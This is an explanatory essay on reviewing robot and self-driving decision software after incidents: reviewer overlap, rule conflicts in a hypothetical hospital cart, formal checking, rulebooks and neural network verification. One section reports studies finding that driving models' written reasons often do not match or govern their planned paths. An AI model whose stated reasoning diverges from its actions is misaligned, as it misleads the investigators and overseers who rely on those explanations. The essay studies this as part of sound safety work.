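If the faults that are easy for Ana to find also tend to be easy for Ben, the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages, so the fraction is below one and the estimate is too low. The estimate can be too high if Ana is an expert on timing and Ben on geometry, and they rarely notice the same faults. For two engineers with similar training, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

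### Faults that are hard for everyone

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers who work separately make the same mistakes, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Some engineers had proposed making critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Voting works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

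Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right results in more than 99.9% of cases. Given their separate failure rates, two or more programs should have failed together in about 127 cases if their failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 cases, nearly ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

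Roughly half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid on paper but can fail in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

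Knight and Leveson measured mistakes made in writing code, and it seems reasonable to me to extend their result to reading code only for some faults. A reviewer who believes that comparing cosines is safe, for example, will approve the line with the cosine error, but a fresh reader may see a mistyped variable name at once. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch such one-off slips more easily, so the faults that remain may be mostly the ones that people share.

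The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Supporters of the voting approach criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue more generally that, at the very high reliability life-critical software needs, no practical experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently.

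When all the reviewers of a robot's decision code miss the same fault, the most likely reason is that nobody on the team imagined the situation that triggers it. If every engineer pictures a stopped school bus from ahead or behind, adding a third reviewer who pictures it the same way will do little to expose a rule that fails when the bus is seen from the side.

### How the incident steers the search

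Reviewers who know about an incident have a strong hint about where to look, and such hints are effective. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed developers, most of whom worked on security-sensitive software, and asked what they focused on in code review. Only nine mentioned security. When then asked about it directly, 111 said they always considered it.

In an experiment on faulty checks of user input, many of the developers who had missed the vulnerability found it after the researchers warned them it was there. Some of the improvement may have come from looking a second time. Even after the warning, 60 participants did not find it.

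Fagan recommended directing inspectors' attention by having them study the types of error that recent inspections had found most often, along with clues for spotting them. His lists covered many types of error, whereas reviewers after an incident focus on one event. Engineers who know that a car drove round a school bus will search for school buses, stop arms and flashing lights. They are probably better than usual at finding the fault behind that event, but they may never open the code that deals with a police officer's hand signals.

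The evidence that a hint makes reviewers miss other faults is weaker than the evidence that it helps them find the suggested one. But following a hint leaves less time to read other code. At the recommended rate, a team with 40 hours of reading time can cover 8,000 lines, or 0.8% of a million-line program. If it spends all 40 hours on the code that handles school buses, it will learn almost nothing about the remaining 99.2%.

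The hint also distorts the overlap estimate. If Ana and Ben both know about the incident, they will both find its cause, and probably any faults next to it, which makes their lists look more complete than they are. It is better to brief one reviewer on the incident and have another read the same code without hearing about it. The team can then leave the incident's own fault out of the calculation. When the incident has been on the news, it is hard to find a reviewer who hasn't heard about it.

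### Language models as reviewers

A language model does not get tired after two hours, so the 5,000 hours of human reading are no longer the main obstacle. Security researchers already use models to search code, and have found faults in widely used programs that people had overlooked for years. These discoveries do not establish the models' yield, because nobody knows how many faults the models missed in the same code.

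The more false alarms a model raises, the less time it saves engineers. Suppose it flags 400 places in a robot's planner and an engineer needs half an hour to judge each one. Judging them all takes 200 hours, in which the engineer could have read 40,000 lines of code. Engineers can check many security reports quickly by running the program on the suspect input and seeing whether it crashes. A report that the rule for passing obstacles can override the school-bus rule takes longer to check, because an engineer has to reconstruct the scene and decide what the car should have done.

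Repeated runs of the same model are not independent reviewers. They share the same training, so they may find and miss the same faults, and an overlap estimate based on them could be far too low. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in writing many versions of a program, now that language models make each version easy to produce. The 1986 result is a reason for caution both there and in review. A person and a model may differ more in which faults they miss, but a developer should measure that difference before relying on it.

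One way to measure how many faults a model finds by reading code is to put faults from past incidents back into an old version of the decision code, then count the faults it finds and its false alarms. The Tempe crash would be a poor choice for this test because the official account has been public since 2019 and may be in the model's training data.

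## Why is a large rule set hard to review?

A large rule set is hard to review because a robot's behaviour depends on which rules apply at the same moment and which of them has priority. Hand-written rules are easier to read than most code, and at five lines a rule and the recommended 200 lines an hour, one person could read a set of 500 in about 12 hours. The reviewer would still have to check the combinations.

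A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 500 rules contain 124,750 pairs and 20,708,500 triples. At one minute each, checking the pairs would take about 2,080 hours, or one person's working year, and checking the triples would take about 166 working years. Most of these combinations are harmless, since a rule about indicator lights can hardly conflict with one about charging the battery, but a reviewer has to establish that before skipping them. A fix that adds one rule to the 500 also creates 500 new pairs and 124,750 new triples.

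The conditions inside the rules also combine. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as "an alarm is sounding" or "a person is near", give 2³⁰ possible situations, or just over a billion. A computer that simulated 1,000 of them a second would take 12 days to finish, and with ten more conditions it would take 35 years. Someone would still have to decide what the robot should have done in each situation.

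### A cart at a fire door

A hypothetical delivery cart in a hospital has two rules. Rule A makes it stop if a person is within a metre. Rule B makes it clear the fire door during an alarm, by driving on through if it is already in the doorway. The developers gave B priority because many people could die if a fire door were blocked. The alarm sounds while the cart is in the doorway and a nurse is standing just in front of it. Both rules apply, and because B has priority, the cart pushes into her.

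The developer's engineers soon find the cause and put A above B. They replay the incident with the new order, and the cart stops short of the nurse. A colleague sees a one-line change with a clear explanation and a passed test, and approves it. At the next alarm, people hurry towards the exit, and the cart detects someone within a metre and stops in the doorway. It stays there while anyone is near, which may be the whole evacuation.

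| Alarm | Cart in doorway | Person within a metre | B above A | A above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Carries on | Carries on |
| No | No | Yes | Stops | Stops |
| No | Yes | No | Carries on | Carries on |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stops | Stops |
| Yes | No | No | Carries on | Carries on |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stops | Stops |
| Yes | Yes | No | Drives out | Drives out |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Drives out, even into a person | Stops and blocks the door |

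Each rule looks correct on its own, and the order of the two rules changes the cart's behaviour in only one of the eight situations. Neither order is right in that situation, because the hospital wants the cart to leave the doorway without touching anybody, perhaps by reversing, and neither rule describes that. Swapping the rules also caused a regression. With the old software, the cart drove out safely when the person within a metre was beside it rather than in front of it. With the new software, the cart blocks the door.

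The review found the cause of the incident, and the fix removed it. But to see the new problem, the reviewer had to think about evacuations, which were outside the scope of the incident report. A robotaxi's rules for passing obstacles and for stopping at school buses can conflict in the same way.

### What automatic checks find

Programs can search a rule set for some of these problems. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), describe one that they built for ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at Stanford on cancer treatment. It looks for four faults:

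- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the broader rule applies whenever the narrower one does.
- Missing rule: a situation calls for a result and no rule supplies it.

The program groups the rules that set the same parameter in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one course of chemotherapy. It then builds a table of every combination of the conditions those rules use. In one example, seven rules set a dose according to the patient's blood counts, the treatment cycle number and the time since radiation therapy. Each condition had two possible values, so the table had eight combinations. The program found a conflict in one combination, a redundancy in another, and two with no rule.

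Grouping the rules keeps the work manageable. If 500 rules fall into 50 separate groups of ten, a checker has 2,250 pairs to compare instead of 124,750. This works for drug doses because a rule about one drug does not conflict with a rule about another. It helps less with a robot, where rules about doors, people, alarms and batteries all control the same wheels.

People still have to judge what the checker finds. Suwa and colleagues say that of the three kinds of inconsistency, only a conflict is certain to be an error. A "missing" rule may belong to a combination that cannot occur. Redundant rules may do no harm until someone revises one and leaves the other unchanged. After an incident, an engineer can easily correct the rule identified in the log and miss the redundant one, which goes on producing the old behaviour. During ONCOCIN's development, the checker found missing rules that the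 cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found real conflicts, most of which arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong context.

CHECK, a later program described in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, also looks for rules that depend on each other in a circle, conditions that can never be true, and conclusions that are never used. It draws a chart of which rules depend on which, so a reviewer can see what else a change might affect.

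A priority order can hide a conflict from this kind of check. Two of ONCOCIN's rules gave different doses in the same situation, but the checker did not count them as conflicting because one was a default that the system tried only if the ordinary rules failed. That convention was sensible for ONCOCIN, but a checker that followed it would report nothing wrong with the hospital cart, before or after the fix, because the priority order always determines whether A or B applies. Reviewers of a robot would do better with a list of every situation in which one rule overrides another that protects people. The cart's list would have had one entry, which someone could have read before the nurse was hurt.

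### XCON and its thousands of rules

XCON, as it was later called, was a rule-based program for configuring computers, and its history shows what happens as a rule set grows. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and a group at Carnegie Mellon University began building it in 1978 to check customers' orders for VAX computers, add missing parts and work out where everything went. A typical machine had about 90 components. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, three earlier attempts had failed, partly because conventional programs made the interactions between their parts hard to understand. DEC hoped that separate rules would be easier to manage.

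The rule counts below come from Bobrow and colleagues, Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987). The numbers of rule pairs are calculated from those counts.

| Stage | Rules | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 1980 | about 750 | 281,000 |
| DEC takes over maintenance, about a year later | about 1,000 | 500,000 |
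| Polit's account, 1984 | 2,500 | 3.1 million |
| Bobrow and colleagues' account, 1986 | about 3,500 | 6.1 million |
| Soloway and colleagues' account, 1987 | 6,200 | 19.2 million |

The number of rules grew about eightfold, and the number of pairs of rules grew nearly seventyfold. Published figures can lag behind the system they describe, so the steep rise in the last year may partly reflect delayed reporting.

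Bobrow and colleagues also break down the first 2,500 or so added rules by purpose. About 35% dealt with new types of computer and 15% with new tasks such as laying out cables. Nearly half refined what the program was already supposed to do. When a new rule interacted badly with earlier ones, the staff sometimes had to redesign a whole set of rules.

Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of a system like XCON. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. According to Soloway and colleagues, about half of the rules were changing every year by 1987, which works out at roughly a dozen every working day. They describe the program's performance as satisfactory but say it was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON in it.

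XCON was still a commercial success, and in 1986 it was configuring more than 97% of VAX-11 orders. A large rule set can handle ordinary cases well even when its engineers struggle to predict the effect of a change. Good everyday performance is therefore poor evidence that they can fix the rules safely after an incident. DEC could also tolerate some mistakes, because a wrong configuration usually just delayed a computer. If a robot developer relied on complaints to reveal bad interactions between rules, further incidents would have to happen first.

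### How many conditions does a failure need?

Testers can skip most of the billion situations if each failure depends on only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions had to hold together to trigger real failures. For example, if a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, the failure depends on two conditions.

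Researchers analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Most failures were triggered by only one or two conditions, and none required more than six. For medical devices, 109 recall records contained enough detail to count the conditions. Testing every pair of settings could have exposed 97% of those faults, and the most complicated fault required four conditions.

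Testing every combination of a few inputs takes far fewer tests than testing every combination of all of them, because each test sets every input at once. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ possible settings, far too many to test. There are 48,450,000 ways to choose four inputs and give them values, but a single test covers 4,845 of those. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 well-chosen tests could cover them all. For a rule set with 30 yes-or-no conditions, the theoretical minimum for covering every combination of six conditions is 64 tests. The practical number is several times larger, but still far below the roughly one billion tests needed to cover every combination of all 30.

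Testing every pair is not enough, however, as the hospital cart shows. Its accident needed three conditions: an alarm, the cart in the doorway and a person within a metre. These four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Alarm | Cart in doorway | Person within a metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

The cart passes all four tests with B above A, and again after the swap. A developer could truthfully say that both versions passed complete pairwise testing.

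*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions. It describes this as very strong assurance, but not a guarantee of finding every defect. Developers who stop at six are assuming that their robot resembles the software in the studies. Those studies could count only failures that somebody had noticed, reported and described well enough. They had to leave out 233 of the 342 medical-device recalls for lack of detail, and a failure that needs eight conditions may be too rare to be reported.

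Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for real-time software and for software whose failures depend on a sequence of events. Both descriptions fit a robot's software. Tests that combine settings at a single moment would not reproduce the repeated changes of classification in the Tempe crash.

Continuous measurements cause another difficulty. Testers have to sort distances into classes, such as "under a metre" and "a metre or more", and assume that the robot behaves the same way throughout each class. A cart whose sensor cannot detect anything closer than 20 centimetres would break this assumption.

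The paper's closest case to a robot is the Remote Agent, software that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Tests of all pairs found more than 80% of the bugs that made the planner produce an incorrect plan or fail to find a workable one. They found only about half of the bugs in the engine that ran the planner and in its interfaces. An incident review that tested only the rules would not cover the engine or the interfaces.

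### Rice's theorem

No program can do this review for every possible piece of decision code. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

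No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether the code never releases the brakes. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P that has nothing to do with brakes and write a new program that runs P and then releases the brakes. The new program would release the brakes exactly when P finishes, so checking it would determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs.

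The theorem only rules out a single method that works on all programs, always finishes and never makes a mistake. Engineers can still prove that a particular program never releases the brakes. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and treat that result as a reason to simplify the code.

Engineers can also avoid this problem by restricting the language in which they write the rules. Rice's theorem depends on programs being able to loop and use memory without limit. A rule set with 30 yes-or-no conditions, a fixed priority order and no memory of the past distinguishes a finite number of situations, so a program can in principle check every one. However, a restricted language can express fewer rules. A cart that has to remember how long it has waited needs a richer language, although a timer with a fixed maximum keeps the number of states finite.

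### Model checking

In model checking, engineers describe a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and they state exactly a property the system should have. A program then explores every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the program produces a sequence of steps that leads to the failure, which reviewers can read as a timeline of a possible incident.

For the hospital cart, the engineers might state two properties: the cart never moves into a person, and if an alarm sounds while it is in the fire doorway, it eventually leaves. With B above A, the model checker would produce the nurse's accident. With A above B, it would produce a sequence in which somebody stays next to the cart forever, so the cart never moves. The engineers could have had either result before the cart entered the hospital.

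Suppose the engineers then add a rule that lets the cart reverse away from people. The model checker finds another failure, in which people stand on both sides of the cart forever. No rule set can satisfy both properties in that case. The engineers can complete the proof by assuming that people eventually step aside, but the proof doesn't apply where that assumption fails, as it may in a corridor full of smoke or patients in beds. Reviewers therefore need to read a proof's assumptions as carefully as its conclusion.

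The number of states is the main practical obstacle, because every additional yes-or-no condition can double it. Modern programs can handle many states without listing each one, but engineers usually still have to work with a simplified model, for instance one that divides a corridor into squares and time into steps. A proof about that model applies to the real cart only as far as the two behave alike.

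Driving researchers have applied such methods to traffic law. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always" and "eventually". It also covers a proposal to write a machine-readable highway code and check vehicles' behaviour using models that include clocks. Rizaldi and colleagues wrote several traffic rules in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and verified some of them, such as keeping a safe distance. A proof about one rule does not cover what the car does when that rule conflicts with another.

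### Rulebooks

A rulebook makes explicit how conflicts between rules are handled. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving-car company, introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a score for how badly a possible outcome violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above it. The rulebook consists of the rules and an order of priority among them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

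If every rule has its own rank, this works like alphabetical order. The planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. In the hospital, rule A could score the energy of any collision with a person, and rule B the seconds that the cart spends in the fire doorway during an alarm. With the nurse in front of the cart and nobody behind it, the scores might be:

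| Option | A: collision energy (joules) | B: seconds in doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Push forward | 20 | 2 |
| Stay still | 0 | 60 |
| Reverse | 0 | 4 |

With A ranked above B, staying still and reversing tie on A, and B breaks the tie in favour of reversing. The failed fix used the same priority order. That order works here because the rules now score outcomes, whereas the original rule A allowed only stopping, which made it impossible to clear the door.

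Two rules in a rulebook may have equal rank, or neither may be ranked against the other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the usual method of adding up weighted penalties corresponds to giving all the rules equal importance. With weights, enough small gains in comfort or speed can outweigh a serious violation. A strict order prevents this. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a rulebook also prevents circular preferences. For example, a cart cannot prefer waiting to reversing, reversing to going round, and going round to waiting.

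Censi and colleagues call adding a rule "a potentially destructive operation", because in general it preserves the existing preferences between outcomes only if the new rule ranks below all the others. They prove that two other changes also preserve those preferences: ranking two rules that previously had no order between them, and merging rules of equal rank, provided that the merged score rises whenever either original score does. A reviewer can quickly tell whether a fix made after an incident is one of these three kinds of change.

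A rule that engineers add because someone was hurt normally goes near the top of the ranking, where it can reverse choices that used to be right. Swapping two ranked rules, as the cart's developers did, can also change earlier choices. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. With lane keeping ranked above clearance, the car stayed in its lane and passed close by. When they reversed the two priorities, it crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

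Rulebooks can be much shorter than 500 rules. In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15, which make 105 pairs. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, but twelve groups make only 66, so people could discuss the order of the groups in an afternoon. Reviewing how the rules behave within and between groups would still take much longer.

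A short rulebook relies heavily on the software that predicts outcomes and searches for the best one. The cart's table treated the reversing time as known and left out the chance that someone would step behind the cart. When outcomes are uncertain, almost any movement near people carries some chance of a collision, and a planner that strictly minimised this chance might never move. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* extends the comparison to uncertain outcomes, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies rulebooks to controlling a robot's movement.

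### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

*Expert System Verification and Validation* quotes the statement that verification "means building the system right". A proof that software meets its specification cannot show whether the engineers are building the right system. For example, a formal proof that Uber's software always applied its one-second braking delay would have been valid, but the car would still have hit the pedestrian.

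Another experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how much the choice of specification can matter. They made two vehicles seem to appear suddenly about 12 metres ahead of a car, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second with limited braking, so it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to slow down. When collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked above the others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way. The second rulebook leads to a faster collision but keeps the car from being at fault. Proving that the planner follows either rulebook perfectly would not help an engineer choose between them. Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, following public debate, should settle such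 priorities, rather than engineers.

Smaller decisions can also change how a drive is judged. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving objectives as formal rules, including one about keeping clear of other vehicles. They could score a drive by its single worst approach or by the sum of all its approaches. Scoring by the worst approach favours a car that is often slightly too close over one that comes very close once, while scoring by the sum can favour the opposite. Both are reasonable translations of "keep your distance".

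Engineers can test a specification against people's judgements. Chang and colleagues say that earlier work on formalising traffic rules had not checked whether the formal rules captured violations in real driving. They compared their own rules with a public dataset of human preferences between driving paths and report that the two aligned well. They also searched simulated scenes, some based on real collision reports, for situations in which driving software broke the rules. Such a search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. The comparison with human preferences is better evidence about the specification than another proof. However, people who judge ordinary driving may never have considered a fire door, a school bus seen from the side or two oncoming cars.

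A formal specification also depends on what its terms refer to. A proof might establish that the hospital cart always stops when "person within a metre" is true. In the software, that condition is true when the sensors and classifier report a person. If they misclassify the nurse as a curtain, the condition is false and the cart can hit her while satisfying every rule in the proof.

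## What can be reviewed when a trained network makes the decision?

When a trained network makes the decision, reviewers can read the code and data that produced the network and the code that surrounds it. The network contains no rule that reviewers could cite to explain a particular choice, so they have to run experiments on it to find out why it made that choice.

More robots now use trained networks to make decisions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how driving developers are moving from hand-written rules to end-to-end models, in which one network turns sensor data into a driving path. Developers can't write a rule for every rare situation, but networks trained on millions of hours of driving can respond sensibly to roadworks or emergency vehicles without being explicitly programmed to. Some robot arms and cars use vision-language-action models, which turn images and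 written instructions into movements.

### What is left to read

Reviewers can still find real faults in five places:

- Training code: a program might mirror some images to create extra examples but forget to mirror the steering.
- Data selection: the developer may have kept thousands of recordings of stopped school buses, almost all from ahead or behind.
- The objective, which is the formula that training tries to minimise: if it measures only the distance from a human driver's path, a two-metre error beside a school bus costs no more than one on an empty road.
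- Code around the network: this prepares the images and turns the network's output into commands. In Tempe, the rule that discarded the pedestrian's tracking history was of this kind.
- Hand-written limits on the output, such as a maximum speed near people.

An outside auditor may have access to only some of these.

### Why a correct reading does not predict one decision

Training usually starts from random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time to improve the average result over all the examples. The code specifies how to make the adjustments, but the network's behaviour in any one scene depends on all the adjustments together.

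*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but different starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test pictures, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. A reviewer who read only the design, the data and the objective would have had the same reasons to approve both classifiers and could not have told which would get a given picture right.

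Most of the steps in a trained network are simple arithmetic, so a patient person could work out its answer for one scene by hand. That calculation would not show which feature of the scene mattered, or what the network would do if the bus were a metre further away.

### Changing one thing in the scene

Reviewers can start by running the recorded sensor data through the same version of the network. If the network produces the same bad path, they have evidence that the fault does not depend on, say, a delay in the car's computer that day. They can then change one feature of the recording at a time. If the path stays the same after they erase the bus's flashing lights, the lights probably had little influence on that decision.

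*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests driving models that write a short reason before they plan a path. When the reason named an object, such as a stopped truck, the researchers used an image-editing program to erase the object from the camera frames and ran the model again. They did this for 425 cases across three models. After each edit, the new reason no longer mentioned the erased object, but the new path did not always match the new reason.

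These edits require care, so Manalu and colleagues corrected the outlines of objects by hand and discarded cases in which a clue remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. Even a convincing edit may contain traces that people overlook but that affect the network's output. Each result also applies only to the scene that was edited, so reviewers need many edited scenes before they can generalise.

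### Written reasons are weak evidence

A driving model's written reason looks like the explanation an investigator wants. Manalu and colleagues tested how much the reason affects the planned path in four driving models. They changed the reason but not the camera images, and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

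For two models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing a reason's meaning moved the path by an average of only 3.26% of the camera effect. Deleting the reason or replacing it with filler moved the path by 15.65%, so the presence of some text mattered more than its meaning. A third model, Alpamayo-1.5, was more sensitive to meaning, at 14% to 19%. Manalu and colleagues consider this coupling weak, but changing the meaning moved the end of the path by 1.6 to 2.1 metres, which could matter a great deal on a road.

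They also checked whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" went that way. AutoVLA did in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5 did in only 71 of 155. Some mismatches may come from the measure, which used the side the path ended on, so a car that nudged right on a road bending left could be counted as going left.

Other experiments support this. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that removing written reasoning from their driving models made little difference to planning, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made planning much worse. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that randomizing the reasoning until it was nonsense had little effect on the driving. An investigator should therefore treat a written reason as a hypothesis and test it by editing the scene.

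### Searching the training data

Reviewers can also look for training scenes that resemble the incident. They can search by label, such as "school bus, stop arm out", or find scenes that produce similar numbers inside the network. The second method can reveal what the network confuses. For example, if the closest matches to a bus seen from the side are all parked lorries, the network may not be distinguishing the two.

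Suppose a search of the training data finds 40,000 stopped school buses, only 12 of them seen from a side street. That suggests a cause and a remedy, but it does not prove that the shortage of side views caused the incident. To test this, the developer would have to retrain the network with more side views and see whether its behaviour improves. Because training runs can differ by chance, the developer would need several runs with the extra scenes and several without.

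A search can also find features that nearly always occur together. If a basket stood in the same place in every demonstration, a robot could learn to move to that place instead of to the basket, and the demonstrations alone would not show which it had learned.

### Looking inside the network

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) investigated a failure of this kind in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The robot model π0.5 could put a tin of soup in a basket, but when they moved the basket five centimetres, the model dropped the soup outside.

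Researchers recorded a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates, during one task, then substituted them for its activations during a different task in a different scene. If the numbers represented an object, the robot arm should have looked for that object in the new scene. Instead, it repeated the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a test on a real arm, the researchers moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres before replaying the activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and grasped either the wrong block or nothing.

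This is more useful than an explanation of one dropped tin because it identifies a mechanism that could cause many failures. But the result was weaker on two other models, where the old path won in only 52.1% and 57.0% of cases.

Researchers can also use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate activations into features that people can name. Grant and colleagues found 79 concepts this way, covering motion, objects and space. In one version, they averaged the activations across the steps of a planned movement. The translation still reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the activations, but putting it back into π0.5 cut the robot's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. A readable summary can therefore reproduce most of the variation and still omit information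 the robot needs.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues changed robots' behaviour by altering activations inside the models that controlled them. But they say that methods for interpreting these models "fall far short of classical robotics pipelines", in which engineers work with explicit models of movement and control.

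### What formal verification can prove

With formal verification, engineers can prove a statement about every input in a range. Take a toy network with one sensor reading x between 0 and 1:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

output = a − b

Suppose the output must never be negative. Since a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, a quick calculation shows only that the output is between −0.5 and 1, so it could still be negative. The verifier then splits the range of x at 0.5. For x up to 0.5, b is zero and the output is between 0 and 0.5. For larger x, a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.5, so the output is at least zero. Together, the two cases prove that the output is never negative. The best tools combine bounds and splits in this way, but each additional neuron (a unit like a or b) can double the number of cases.

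Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this now goes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. These were some of the problems, with sizes given as the number of learned values (parameters):

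| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 each | Ten properties of the turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simpler model's | 60 of 60 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Recognition of 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |

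The aircraft collision problems once took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. π0.5 has about 3 billion, some 230,000 times as many as one of the collision networks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that formal verification of end-to-end driving systems is much less developed than ordinary benchmarking.

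Image networks are hard to verify because of their inputs as well as their size. The collision networks have five inputs describing the aircraft, so engineers can state a property in physical terms. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that covers every picture of a school bus, so engineers prove something narrower, such as that small changes to one picture will not change its label. The camera movements in the indoor test were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a proof for movements that small would not cover a bus seen from another street.

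Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 verification tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one otherwise strong tool did so 94 times. Reviewers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to trust the tool when it reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require proofs that others can check.

### Do hand-written safety layers solve the problem?

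Some researchers accept that the network will remain hard to read and add readable rules that can override its output. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that checks each driving command against explicit traffic rules and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes an earlier system, SafetyNet, with a rule-based layer that can change a path if the car could not physically follow it or if it breaks traffic rules or is likely to cause a collision.

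If a layer of rules checks the network's proposals, reviewers can read the rules, search them for conflicts and log which one applied. A bad proposal from the network does less harm if the layer catches it.

These rules, like the hospital cart's, work only if the robot perceives the scene correctly. The guard works with any driving model that exposes its scene signals, so it relies on that model's perception. *Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) also points out that backup planning is vulnerable to sensor failures when it depends on perception.

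One response is to add a second perception path that doesn't use learning. The system in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) fits simple shapes to clusters of sensor data, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This could stop a car from hitting something solid that its network has misclassified. It would help much less with obeying a school bus's signals, because a rectangle doesn't show whether red lights are flashing. With hand-written layers, collision avoidance is therefore easier to review than obedience to signs, lights and gestures.

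### Retraining can break unrelated cases

Engineers who edit a rule can often list the situations in which the robot's behaviour changes, as with the eight rows for the hospital cart. But retraining a network may change any of its numbers, and the same numbers help determine its behaviour in many unrelated scenes, so the fix for a school bus could alter what the car does at a roundabout.

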